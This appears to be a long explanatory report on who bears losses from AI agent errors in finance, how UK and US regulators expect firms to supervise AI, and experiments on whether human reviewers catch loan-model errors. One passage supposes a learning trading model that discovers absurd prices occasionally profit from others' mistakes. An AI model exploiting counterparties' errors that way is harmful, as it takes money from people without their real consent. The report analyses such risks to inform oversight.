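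Many mistakes involve no fraud. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, and one that behaves differently after a change to its model. The scam rules do not apply to these mistakes, so who bears the loss depends on whether the payment was within the customer's permission. The law firm opposes making customers bear the risk of every payment that the software technically allowed, because they would then have little reason to trust agents. It also opposes making providers pay for every unexpected outcome, because useful automation might become too expensive to offer.

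A customer can improve her position by setting precise limits on the agent. If she lets it pay up to £1,000 only to suppliers whose bank details she has checked, she has a strong claim that a payment to new details was unauthorised. If she tells it to "keep the suppliers happy", the bank has the better argument that she authorised the payment.

The FCA's consumer guidance describes two possible approaches, approving each transaction or letting an agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Approving each transaction has mixed effects on the customer's right to a refund. If she approves a fraudster's invoice, she has authorised the payment, but the scam rules apply because the fraudster has deceived a human being. If she approves a genuine invoice twice, neither set of rules helps, and she has to ask the supplier for her money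 back.

Paying by credit card may not protect the customer either. Under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, a UK card issuer can be liable alongside a shop that breaks its contract. The consumer group Which? warned the FCA that issuers may deny liability if the customer bought from the shop through a third party's shopping agent.

American law is no clearer. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the protections "murky". Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised payments. But the limit generally doesn't cover payments made by a person she gave access to her account, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The rule defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent doesn't count as one, although the company that runs it might.

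The UK government published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) in July to seek views on how the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments should adapt to AI agents, the law firm Linklaters reports. Until the government decides, the loss from an agent's mistake could fall on the customer, the developer, the payment provider or the merchant, as Pinsent Masons, another law firm, points out.

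### The FCA's statement on agents

On 24 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for companies that build or use agents in finance. In October the UK's four digital regulators had jointly published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents.

The FCA still holds that a regulated firm and its senior managers keep their duties even when an outside supplier built the system. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates and what controls it needs. They should also prepare for customers who use AI agents to deal with them. A bank would have to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to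 do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

A bank that followed the advice would at least know what limits the small business had set, although the business still could not be sure of getting its £900 back. If the bank never asked about those limits, it would have little evidence that the owner consented to the payment.

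The statement's warning to technology companies may matter more to customers. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent provides payment services, arranges credit or gives financial advice. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) adds that the FCA can intervene against companies that offer regulated services without approval, and has said it will if necessary. A company may also come to need authorisation as its product changes, for example if an app that compares savings accounts starts moving the money.

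Whether a firm is authorised affects how a customer can recover her loss. She can take a complaint about an authorised firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for her and can order the firm to pay. This is especially useful for complaints based on the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, because she cannot sue for a breach of that duty but the ombudsman can take it into account. Against an unauthorised app, she would usually have to go to court. For some kinds of regulated business, such as arranging investments, the Financial Services and Markets Act lets her recover what she paid under the agreement and claim compensation.

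### A trade at 250 times the market price

A customer whose broker's program sells her shares at an absurdly low price can usually claim against the broker, which generally owes her a duty to seek the best available result. Whether the trade itself stands is harder to decide, because the buyer may want to keep its profit. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020.

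Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program written largely by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's founders. On 19 April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut off the program that normally supplied most of the platform's prices. With few orders left on the market, the platform's software classed two customers trading with borrowed money as no longer having enough collateral. It closed their positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, for them at the best price on offer.

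The only substantial offer came from B2C2. Boonen had set his program to quote 10 bitcoins for one ether whenever it lacked the data to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold around 309 ether for around 3,092 bitcoins, compared with about 12 at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were never binding because the two customers believed they would trade at something like market prices. Singapore law treats a contract as void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what the other side knew, and no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

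The majority decided that the relevant knowledge was Boonen's. His program was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same result), so it did only what he had told it to. The judges asked whether, at any time from when he wrote the program to when the trades were made, he had known that someone would accept the 10-bitcoin offer only by mistake, and whether he had meant to profit from that. They accepted that he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when data ran short. The majority also thought that the customers were mistaken about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract. Quoine therefore lost four to one.

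Jonathan Mance dissented and would have let Quoine reverse the trades. In his view, the question was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them. She would have realised at once, from a price 250 times the market rate, that something had gone badly wrong.

His approach looks better suited to AI that learns. If a trading model discovers by trial and error that absurd offers occasionally make money, nobody has chosen the price. The programmer can truthfully say that she never thought about it, so under the majority's test the firm would probably keep the money. However, the majority's reasoning was about deterministic programs, and a later court could distinguish a learning model. The decision does not bind courts in other countries, including England.

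A firm that profits from other people's errors may be safer in contract law if it does not monitor its trades. Nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades, and this did not hurt its case. If an employee had seen the price beforehand, realised that someone was making a mistake and let the trades go through, Quoine would have had a much stronger argument, because anything B2C2 knew up to the moment of the trade counted. However, a regulated broker that failed to monitor its program would be breaking other rules.

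A contract clause letting Quoine cancel trades at "aberrant" prices caused by a system failure could have avoided its dispute with B2C2. Quoine had written such a clause but had only put it on its website, and the trial judge held that this did not make it part of the contract. Established stock exchanges generally have rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades, but these do not protect everyone. An investor who sold at the bottom of the five-minute fall that Citigroup caused in 2022 had no contract with Citigroup and would have found it very hard to make the bank pay.

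### Moving the loss to the vendor

A firm that has compensated its customers may try to recover the money from the vendor that supplied the faulty system. Its chances depend mainly on their contract. The vendor may promise that the system meets a certain standard, or agree to reimburse the firm for particular claims, but it usually caps its liability, often at a year's fees.

Suppose the software update that led to 300 self-employed applicants being wrongly refused came from a vendor that charges the lender €200,000 a year. If each applicant can prove a loss of €1,800, the lender owes €540,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the lender can recover at most €200,000 and bears at least €340,000. The cap does not limit the applicants' claims against the lender, because they never agreed to it.

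Freshfields suggests that payment firms share risk with the developers of AI agents by contract while the law remains unsettled. The contract has to fit data protection law, which normally places primary liability on the firm that decides how to use the data. A vendor that goes beyond its instructions can take on that liability too. Ashfords warns that a payment may pass through an AI company, an app, a wallet and a bank, and that each provider's contracts describe it as a minor intermediary. It recommends settling in advance who checks the customer's permissions, who tests changes to the model, who must keep the records and who pays.

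A contract clause cannot transfer a regulatory duty, because the regulator is not a party to the contract. Even the cost of a fine may be hard to pass on. The FCA forbids firms from insuring against its penalties. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket chain from recovering a competition fine from the directors and employees it blamed, because the law had made the company itself responsible.

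### Can a penalty clause guarantee real oversight?

A lender may want more than a refund from a vendor that promises to have experts check the model's output, because the lender cannot easily tell from that output whether they do. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, has built a mathematical model of one solution, in which the vendor promises to pay a large sum if its service fails. Only a vendor with real experts can afford this promise, because it will rarely have to pay.

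The sum a vendor promises to pay for a failure has to be larger than the customer's loss, because she will not be able to prove every failure. If a failure would cost her £100,000 and she could prove it half the time, the vendor must promise at least £200,000 for her to be fully covered on average. Proof becomes harder when the customer checks the work with an AI built on the same underlying model as the vendor's, since both may make the same mistake. The vendor must also be able to afford the promised sum, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise.

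That last condition is a problem because courts often refuse to enforce penalty clauses, which set a sum owed for breaking a contract. American courts generally require such sums to be close to the loss. In English law since the *Cavendish* case of 2015, a clause is valid unless the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party the clause protects. Keeping capable human reviewers might be such an interest.

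Bauer sees a circular dependency. In the model, a court recognises the interest only where clauses of that kind actually separate vendors with experts from those without, but whether they do depends on how much people expect courts to enforce. The expected limit, *m*, is a multiple of the actual loss and changes according to the formula 1 + λ × F(*m*). F(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise of *m* times the loss is large enough to separate the vendors, and λ is how far beyond the loss courts will enforce a promise when they recognise the interest.

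In the model, a vendor shows that its oversight is real by promising to pay customers a multiple of their loss. The multiple that courts will enforce is 1 plus λ times the share of cases in which the promise works, and λ is set at 3 for England. If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, the promise works in about 46% of cases, which raises the expected multiple to 1 + 3 × 0.46, or 2.38. The promise then works in more cases, and the multiple keeps rising until it settles at 4. But if people start out expecting less than 1.77, the promise works in too few cases and the multiple falls to 1. Customers can then recover only their actual loss, and no promise can show that a vendor's oversight is real. Both 1 and 4 are fixed points, where courts enforce the multiple that people expect.

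This makes insurance important, because a vendor that loses its cover may be unable to pay 1.77 times the loss, regardless of what the courts would enforce. Some insurers began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. In the model, a gap of one period would do no lasting harm, but if vendors could pay only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, the expected multiple would fall to 1 and stay there even after insurers restored cover.

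The mathematics follows from the assumptions, and a computer has checked its core, but the assumptions are open to question. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the upkeep of human expertise as a legitimate interest, and chose the figures to fit legal sources instead of estimating them from data. Judges also seem unlikely to ask whether a clause separates good vendors from bad ones across a market, since they usually look at the parties in front of them. In *ParkingEye*, decided together with *Cavendish*, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park because it served the operator's interest in managing the spaces.

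Lenders can also avoid the rule against penalties, because it applies only to sums due for breaking a contract. A lender could instead pay a low basic fee and add a bonus for each month in which the vendor's experts find a set share of the errors the lender has planted. Bauer accepts that such substitutes limit the damage to the cost of drafting them.

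## Do human reviewers catch the errors they are meant to catch?

Much of the law on supervision assumes that a competent person who checks a machine's output will notice its errors. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption with loan decisions, and the results are mostly discouraging. People often ignore good advice from a model and are poor at telling which advice is bad. Loan officers do better when they can get information the model doesn't have.

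### A lending experiment with professionals

In 2023 researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany used AI advice. About half worked in banking and half in human resources. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment. The researchers first recruited members of the public to play the applicants. In the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and could send any amount back to the lender. The bankers then chose which applicant to lend to in each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the people they chose repaid more.

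One group of bankers decided without AI advice. A second group got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality in its predictions, and a third got advice from a "fair" AI that used neither.

| Group | Average repaid by the applicants they chose | Average if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |

The bankers who worked alone did no better than chance. The others received AI advice, but it didn't help because they barely used it. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers' shorter conference paper, calls this algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a model's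 advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also rated the two as equally fair. Across both professions, participants without AI tended to favour women. The generic AI, which strongly preferred men, turned this into a bias against women and made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

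People who mostly ignored the AI still absorbed its bias, probably because the generic AI pushed almost every choice between a man and a woman in the same direction, so a slight influence on each one was enough to shift the totals.

The experiment may exaggerate what the bankers lost by ignoring the AI, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants. The task also differed from a loan review, since the bankers had only six facts about each person, saw no documents, and could not phone anyone with questions. The results show how professionals use advice, but a lender can't use them to estimate what share of its wrong refusals a reviewer would find.

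### Members of the public and a default model

An older experiment tested more directly whether people notice when a model is wrong. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), asked 732 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to each estimate the risk of default on 40 loans. The loans came from the American company Lending Club, and the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted.

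They scored each estimate as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Someone who estimated a 30% risk of default for a borrower who repaid would score 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The loan details only | 0.757 |
| The model's prediction, then the true outcome after each loan | 0.779 |
| The model's prediction | 0.802 |
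| The model's prediction, after making their own | 0.813 |
| (The model alone) | 0.823 |

The model's predictions improved people's estimates, but copying the predictions would have improved them more. Confident participants were no more accurate than hesitant ones, and in two groups they were less accurate. In four of the five groups that saw the model's predictions, people relied on poor predictions as much as on good ones. The fifth group also saw which facts had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Its members relied more on the better predictions, but the explanations did not improve their overall performance.

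These participants were not loan officers, and the model was much simpler than current ones. But the European professionals showed the same weakness four years later, and they too had an explanation of how each characteristic affected the AI's grade.

### Loan officers who knew more than the model

Evidence from real loan files is more favourable. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. The lender's AI system recommended whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then met the applicant online, usually for about half an hour, and made the final decision.

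The researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the lender would have earned by following the AI. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan from following the AI. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

Officers tended to do better when they found new information. They contributed more on loans where they had written long comments or noted that the borrower's family would help with repayment. They contributed less when they asked for documents the AI had already processed, such as financial statements. Chen and colleagues interpret these requests as a sign of algorithm aversion, but officers may simply have asked for more documents in difficult cases.

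This is limited evidence about refusals. The lender could not legally keep data on rejected applicants, so nobody can tell how often its officers confirmed a wrong refusal. The AI's profit is also an estimate, which assumes among other things that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. Still, the officers were clearly willing to disagree with the AI, which had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans they approved.

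There is still little evidence from real lenders. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crediting Humans* that regulators increasingly rely on a human in the loop, although researchers know little about how this works in practice.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the best-known reason reviewers miss errors. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Loan reviewers could make the same mistake. A reviewer who first sees a score of 540 against a threshold of 580 may take an applicant's uneven income as a sign of risk. If she had read the bank statements first, she might have recognised a seasonal business.

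The radiologists trusted their AI too much and the European bankers trusted theirs too little. These findings are compatible because in both cases people's reliance on the advice had little to do with whether it was right. A firm that warns its reviewers about automation bias may only make them reject more advice, both correct and incorrect.

Errors are also rare, and EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when a system seldom fails. Each of the invented lender's four reviewers handles 1,500 refusals a month. If 5% of those refusals are wrong, a reviewer who confirms every one is still right 95% of the time. She is unlikely to hear about her mistakes, because refused applicants never get the chance to show that they would have repaid. In follow-up interviews, the European professionals complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been correct.

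Green and Chen's participants, however, did worse when they got immediate feedback on each loan's outcome. After the first result, many began to estimate risks of 0% or 100%, as if they could know what each borrower would do. A monthly report on groups of similar files might teach reviewers more than the outcomes of individual loans.

Time pressure makes these problems worse. Ben Green, first author on the Mechanical Turk study, told the *Financial Times* that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). At the Chinese lender, officers contributed less during the busiest hours and around holidays. They still had far longer than Cigna's doctors, who allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

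More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the right information. If an applicant's file contains a stranger's €900 debt, the reviewer sees the same entry the model used. She could study it for an hour without finding anything wrong, unless she can check it against the applicant's address and date of birth or call the applicant. Citigroup's trader also lacked information, because the warning about the size of the whole basket gave no figure.

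Finally, disagreeing with the system can be risky for the reviewer. She can be blamed if she reverses a refusal and the borrower defaults, but probably nobody will ever know if she confirms a refusal that was wrong. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three categories to decide how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above. The 13 professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

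Incentives can also worsen reviewers' decisions. At a Chinese lender, loan officers who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues made less profitable decisions. In July 2024, the lender began giving loan quality and quantity equal weight in officers' evaluations. After that, personal ties between officers and borrowers harmed decisions less, but algorithm aversion and tiredness harmed them more.

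### What 4.8 minutes per file can achieve

The invented lender's reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each of 6,000 refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the refusals are wrong, and that the reviewers catch 40% of these but also reverse 3% of the sound refusals.

| | Total | Reversed | Left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Sound refusals | 5,700 | 171 | 5,529 |

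Human review increases the lender's mistakes from 300 to 351. The reviewers correct 120 wrong refusals but miss the other 180, and they add 171 mistaken approvals. They handle 97% of the sound refusals correctly, but there are 19 sound refusals for every wrong one, so a 3% error rate adds more mistakes than the reviewers correct. To reduce the total, they would have to reverse fewer than about 2.1% of the sound refusals.

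The review gets loans for 120 people who should have had them. Some of the 171 borrowers approved by mistake will repay anyway, but others will default and end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how the lender weighs these outcomes, not only on the total number of errors, and the lender can't weigh them until it has measured both kinds of error.

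The override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change, would hide the problem. The reviewers reverse 291 of 6,000 refusals, or 4.9%, and 59% of those reversals are mistakes. A manager who saw only the override rate and knew that about 5% of refusals were wrong might conclude that the reviewers had found nearly all the wrong refusals.

If the volume grows tenfold and the lender hires nobody, reviewers have 29 seconds per file, enough to read a score and a reason code but not a bank statement. If they then caught only 10% of the errors, they would miss 2,700 of the 3,000 wrong refusals each month, and the lender would still record all 60,000 files as reviewed by a person.

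### Can a weak check do harm?

Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that such policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems, because they create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

Something similar could happen at the invented lender. Its head of lending would probably not buy a model that wrongly refuses 300 people a month if nobody checked it. She agrees when the vendor assures her that four people will review every refusal. Otherwise, she might have insisted on a better model. Cutting the rate of wrong refusals from 5% to 3% would help 120 people a month, as many as the reviewers do. If the improved model approved no more bad risks than before, it would also avoid the reviewers' 171 mistaken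 approvals.

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could adopt the system only after democratic review and approval. A private lender has no voters, so its board or regulator would have to review and approve the system instead. The evidence requirement is easier to apply to lenders, because they can test their reviewers on old files before relying on them.

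EDPS reaches a similar diagnosis in its list of 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. Several of them apply directly to lending:

- **The system will hand unusual cases to a person.** Many systems have no mechanism for this and simply produce an answer.
- **People and machines do better together.** They can also combine human slowness and bias with a machine's inflexibility.
- **Explanations improve oversight.** In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice with a simple explanation led to worse choices of antidepressant.
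- **Oversight makes up for a poor system.** IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it.

Green's argument depends on what a firm would do if it could not point to a human reviewer. If it would build a better model or keep the decision with people, the reviewer does harm by making the bad model acceptable. But if it would use the same model with no review, the 120 people whose loans the reviewers saved would be worse off. Experience at lenders suggests both happen. The Chinese company ran its lending without human decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, and brought officers back partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more.

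The EDPS would keep human oversight as one safeguard among several, and wants firms to make the system accurate before they add a human reviewer.

### Designing a better review

The best-tested improvement is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the score. In Green and Chen's loan task, this raised reviewers' average performance from 0.802 to 0.813, which closed about half the remaining gap to the model. It takes longer because reviewers have to assess the whole file themselves, and it did not make them better judges of their own accuracy.

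People in this group averaged 0.799 on their first guesses, made before they saw the model's prediction for each loan, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the model. They had apparently learned from its earlier predictions. This is useful training, but a reviewer who learns to judge loans as the model does may also learn its blind spots, which is the danger Baum and Laux describe.

The Chinese data give some support for requiring reasons, since officers had to document every decision and those who wrote more added more value. But this is only a correlation. An officer who has learned something useful will naturally write more, and making a colleague write as much would not give him that knowledge. Sargeant and colleagues' proposal would require reasons for agreeing with the model as well as for disagreeing, because if only overrides needed an explanation, agreeing would become the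 quickest way to clear the queue.

Selective review could help more, because it gives each file enough time. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from its research on lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. The invented lender's other option was to review 960 files for half an hour each. Suppose that its reviewers then catch 80% of the wrong refusals they see and reverse only 1% of the sound ones:

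| Which files they review | Wrong refusals corrected | Mistaken approvals added | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,000, for 4.8 minutes each | 120 | 171 | 351 |
| 960 chosen at random | 38 | 9 | 271 |
| 960 chosen so that 20% are wrong | 154 | 8 | 154 |

Careful review of a random sample leaves fewer errors than hurried review of every file, but it helps far fewer wrongly rejected applicants. To do better on both counts, the lender has to select files that are more likely to contain errors. Selecting files close to the threshold would find many doubtful cases but miss an applicant whose score is far too low because a stranger's large debt was attributed to them. The EDPS recommends closer scrutiny of high-risk and low-confidence cases, along with a sample that represents different groups of people.

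Adding a second reviewer has limited benefit. Suppose two people check each file independently, with the same error rates as before. If either can reverse a refusal, they correct 192 of the 300 wrong refusals but also reverse about 337 sound ones. If both must agree, they reverse only about five sound refusals but correct just 48 wrong ones. With the same staff, each reviewer would have 2.4 minutes per file, so the error rates would probably rise. The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, which is more realistic than assigning two reviewers to all 6,000 files.

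EDPS also describes a method that airports use to keep baggage screeners alert. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image, then tells the screener whether she spotted it. A lender could similarly add old files with known errors to its reviewers' queue. It would need to choose them carefully, because it is harder to establish that a refusal was wrong than that an image contains a gun. Also, reviewers who see only obvious mistakes will learn to look only for those.

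Newer AI might make reviewers better. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested a method that adapts which of a language model's analyses people see while they consider an AI's recommendation. In an income-prediction task, participants who used it were more accurate than those who worked alone and those in the control group. But average accuracy can rise simply because people follow good advice more often, so a lender would still have to check whether its reviewers caught more of the bad advice.

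In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee and Alvero (2026) designed a randomised experiment in college admissions to test whether an expert decides differently when she sees a more favourable score for the same applicant. A lender could run a similar test on closed files. If two equally defensible models score an applicant at 560 and 600, the lender could show each score to a random half of its reviewers. If reviewers tend to refuse her at 560 and approve her at 600, they are passing on the model's errors.

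### Banks and bored reviewers

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported in June that bank leaders were starting to worry about automation complacency, in which workers stop noticing the mistakes of models that are usually right.

Better models could add to this worry. Suppose the invented lender improves its model until only 1% of its 6,000 monthly refusals are wrong. If its reviewers still catch 40% of the errors and reverse 3% of the sound refusals, they will correct 24 wrong refusals and add 178 mistaken approvals. The lender would make 214 mistakes a month with the review and 60 without it.

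## How does a firm prove that its supervision was adequate?

A lender's ordinary records show only that a person signed every refusal, so they won't reveal whether its reviewers add more mistakes than they correct, and they won't convince a regulator that supervision was adequate. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed, and the PRA fined Carlos Abarca over an assurance he had not properly checked. A firm has to show who was responsible for each system and what they could do about it. It also has to show that the people checking the output noticed errors. UK firms have got further with the first task, since far more of them have AI policies than monitor their systems.

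### From the board down

No single rulebook describes the whole structure. The fullest British version is the PRA's supervisory statement on model risk management, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It covers how a bank identifies and classifies its models, governs them, develops and uses them, validates them independently, and limits the damage from weak ones. It applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, but many of the same parts recur in the AI Act, the OCC's framework for examiners and the Earnest settlement. At the hypothetical lender they might look like this:

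| Part | What happens at the lender | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Directors decide which decisions AI may make and how many wrong refusals they will tolerate | Minutes showing what they asked and decided |
| Inventory | The lender lists every AI system, including those inside software it buys | Purpose, supplier, version, risk level and date of last test |
| Named owner | The head of lending answers for the credit model | A signed statement, and handover notes when the owner changes |
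| Approval | Nobody launches or materially changes a system without permission | The version approved, its test results and any conditions |
| Independent challenge | Someone outside the lending team looks for faults in the model and the review | A report, with the owner's reply to each finding |
| Monitoring | An analyst tracks refusals, errors and complaints across groups of applicants | Dated reports, with the figures that trigger action |
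| Escalation | Bad figures reach someone who can act the same day | The time of the alert, who received it and what they did |
| Switching off | Named employees can stop the system without asking first | A list of those employees and the result of the last drill |

In October 2025, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies, who agreed that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how banks classify, inventory, monitor and validate their models. A bank cannot monitor a system missing from its inventory, and AI can go unlisted when a supplier adds it to a product the bank already uses.

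A language model also has more parts to list than a credit score. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the industry group, which advises the Bank, discussed how SS1/23 applies to prompts and to the layers that retrieve documents for a model. The question matters for approval after a material change. If an employee adds "be cautious with irregular income" to a loan-assessment agent's instructions, the agent may refuse more self-employed applicants even though its supplier has changed nothing. The lender should therefore record the versions of both the prompt and the model, and treat a change to either as a possible reason to test again.

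Escalation fails when a warning reaches people who have no duty to read it, as with the 97 emails at Knight Capital. The lender could require the analyst to phone the head of lending the same day if the refusal rate for any large group rises by five percentage points in a week. The log would then record how long she took to respond, which is better evidence than a chart of reporting lines.

Whether managers would switch off a model depends partly on what could replace it. Without its model, the lender would have to assess 20,000 applications a month by hand. At half an hour each, this would take 10,000 hours, and its four reviewers have 480. Stopping the model would stop nearly all lending, so managers would hesitate to do it even with good cause. The decision would be easier if the lender kept a simpler scorecard or the last approved version of the model tested and ready to use. O’Hanlon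 (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reports the regulator's concern about firms that depend too heavily on their suppliers. At three roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held in late 2025, some participants thought that changing AI providers could become harder as agents spread through a firm's core processes.

The board cannot read all these records, but it needs more than an assurance that they exist. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA reviewed how firms use advanced AI in cyber defence and reported that risk committees and senior leaders may need a clearer view of how it affects risk and dependence on suppliers. For the lender, a one-page monthly report might be enough if it gave the estimated number of wrong refusals, the share of test errors that reviewers caught, and the findings that managers had left unresolved for more than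 60 days.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

In response to the Treasury Committee's call for guidance, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. The document collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI with the regulator's support. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

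*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that firms have deployed AI faster than they have learned to govern it, and that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that more than 200 firms had failings and that lawyers expect supervisory and enforcement action.

These weaknesses can reinforce one another. If nobody compares refusals across groups, a faulty update can go unnoticed. If nobody is clearly responsible for the model either, each manager who hears a complaint can assume that another is investigating.

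The paper creates no new rules. Addleshaw Goddard describes the FCA's position on AI as applying existing rules, including the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime. A firm therefore cannot breach the examples, but FCA supervisors can ask why it does something the FCA has called poor practice. Latham & Watkins expects more scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

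Lawyers disagree about how much the paper helps. Before it appeared, Ropes & Gray described it as the expected practical benchmark for firms, based partly on an online survey in which they could submit their own examples. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, was disappointed with the paper and argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it explains little about what the regulator expects. Any guidance by example is limited in this way, since the lender's head of lending cannot tell from another firm's good practice whether 4.8 minutes per file is enough at hers. However, most firms at the Bank of England's roundtables did not yet want detailed rules for AI, and some had suggested that regulators share examples instead.

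Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, said that insurers' governance has to distinguish between uses of AI and set suitable controls for each, because AI creates different risks in different parts of a business (Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*). Evidence of supervision has to be specific to each use too. A regulator cannot tell from a policy promising "human review of all AI outputs" how well anyone checks an insurer's life insurance prices.

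Evidence about a bought system must come partly from the supplier. In April, after engaging with around 140 firms during 2025, the FCA reported that they struggled to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks (MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026)). Firms also told the Bank of England that contract talks took longer because AI suppliers varied in how well they knew the rules for regulated firms. A lender has the most bargaining power before it signs. It can use the contract to secure notice of updates, access to logs and the supplier's test results, which it may otherwise be unable to get when a regulator asks for them.

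### American model guidance and independent challenge

American banks have long experience of proving that they control their models, but the guidance they followed changed on 17 April 2026. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had written in 2011 with a shorter statement of principles, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and its examiners' handbook on model risk.

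The new guidance covers how banks develop, use, validate, monitor and govern models, including those they buy. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

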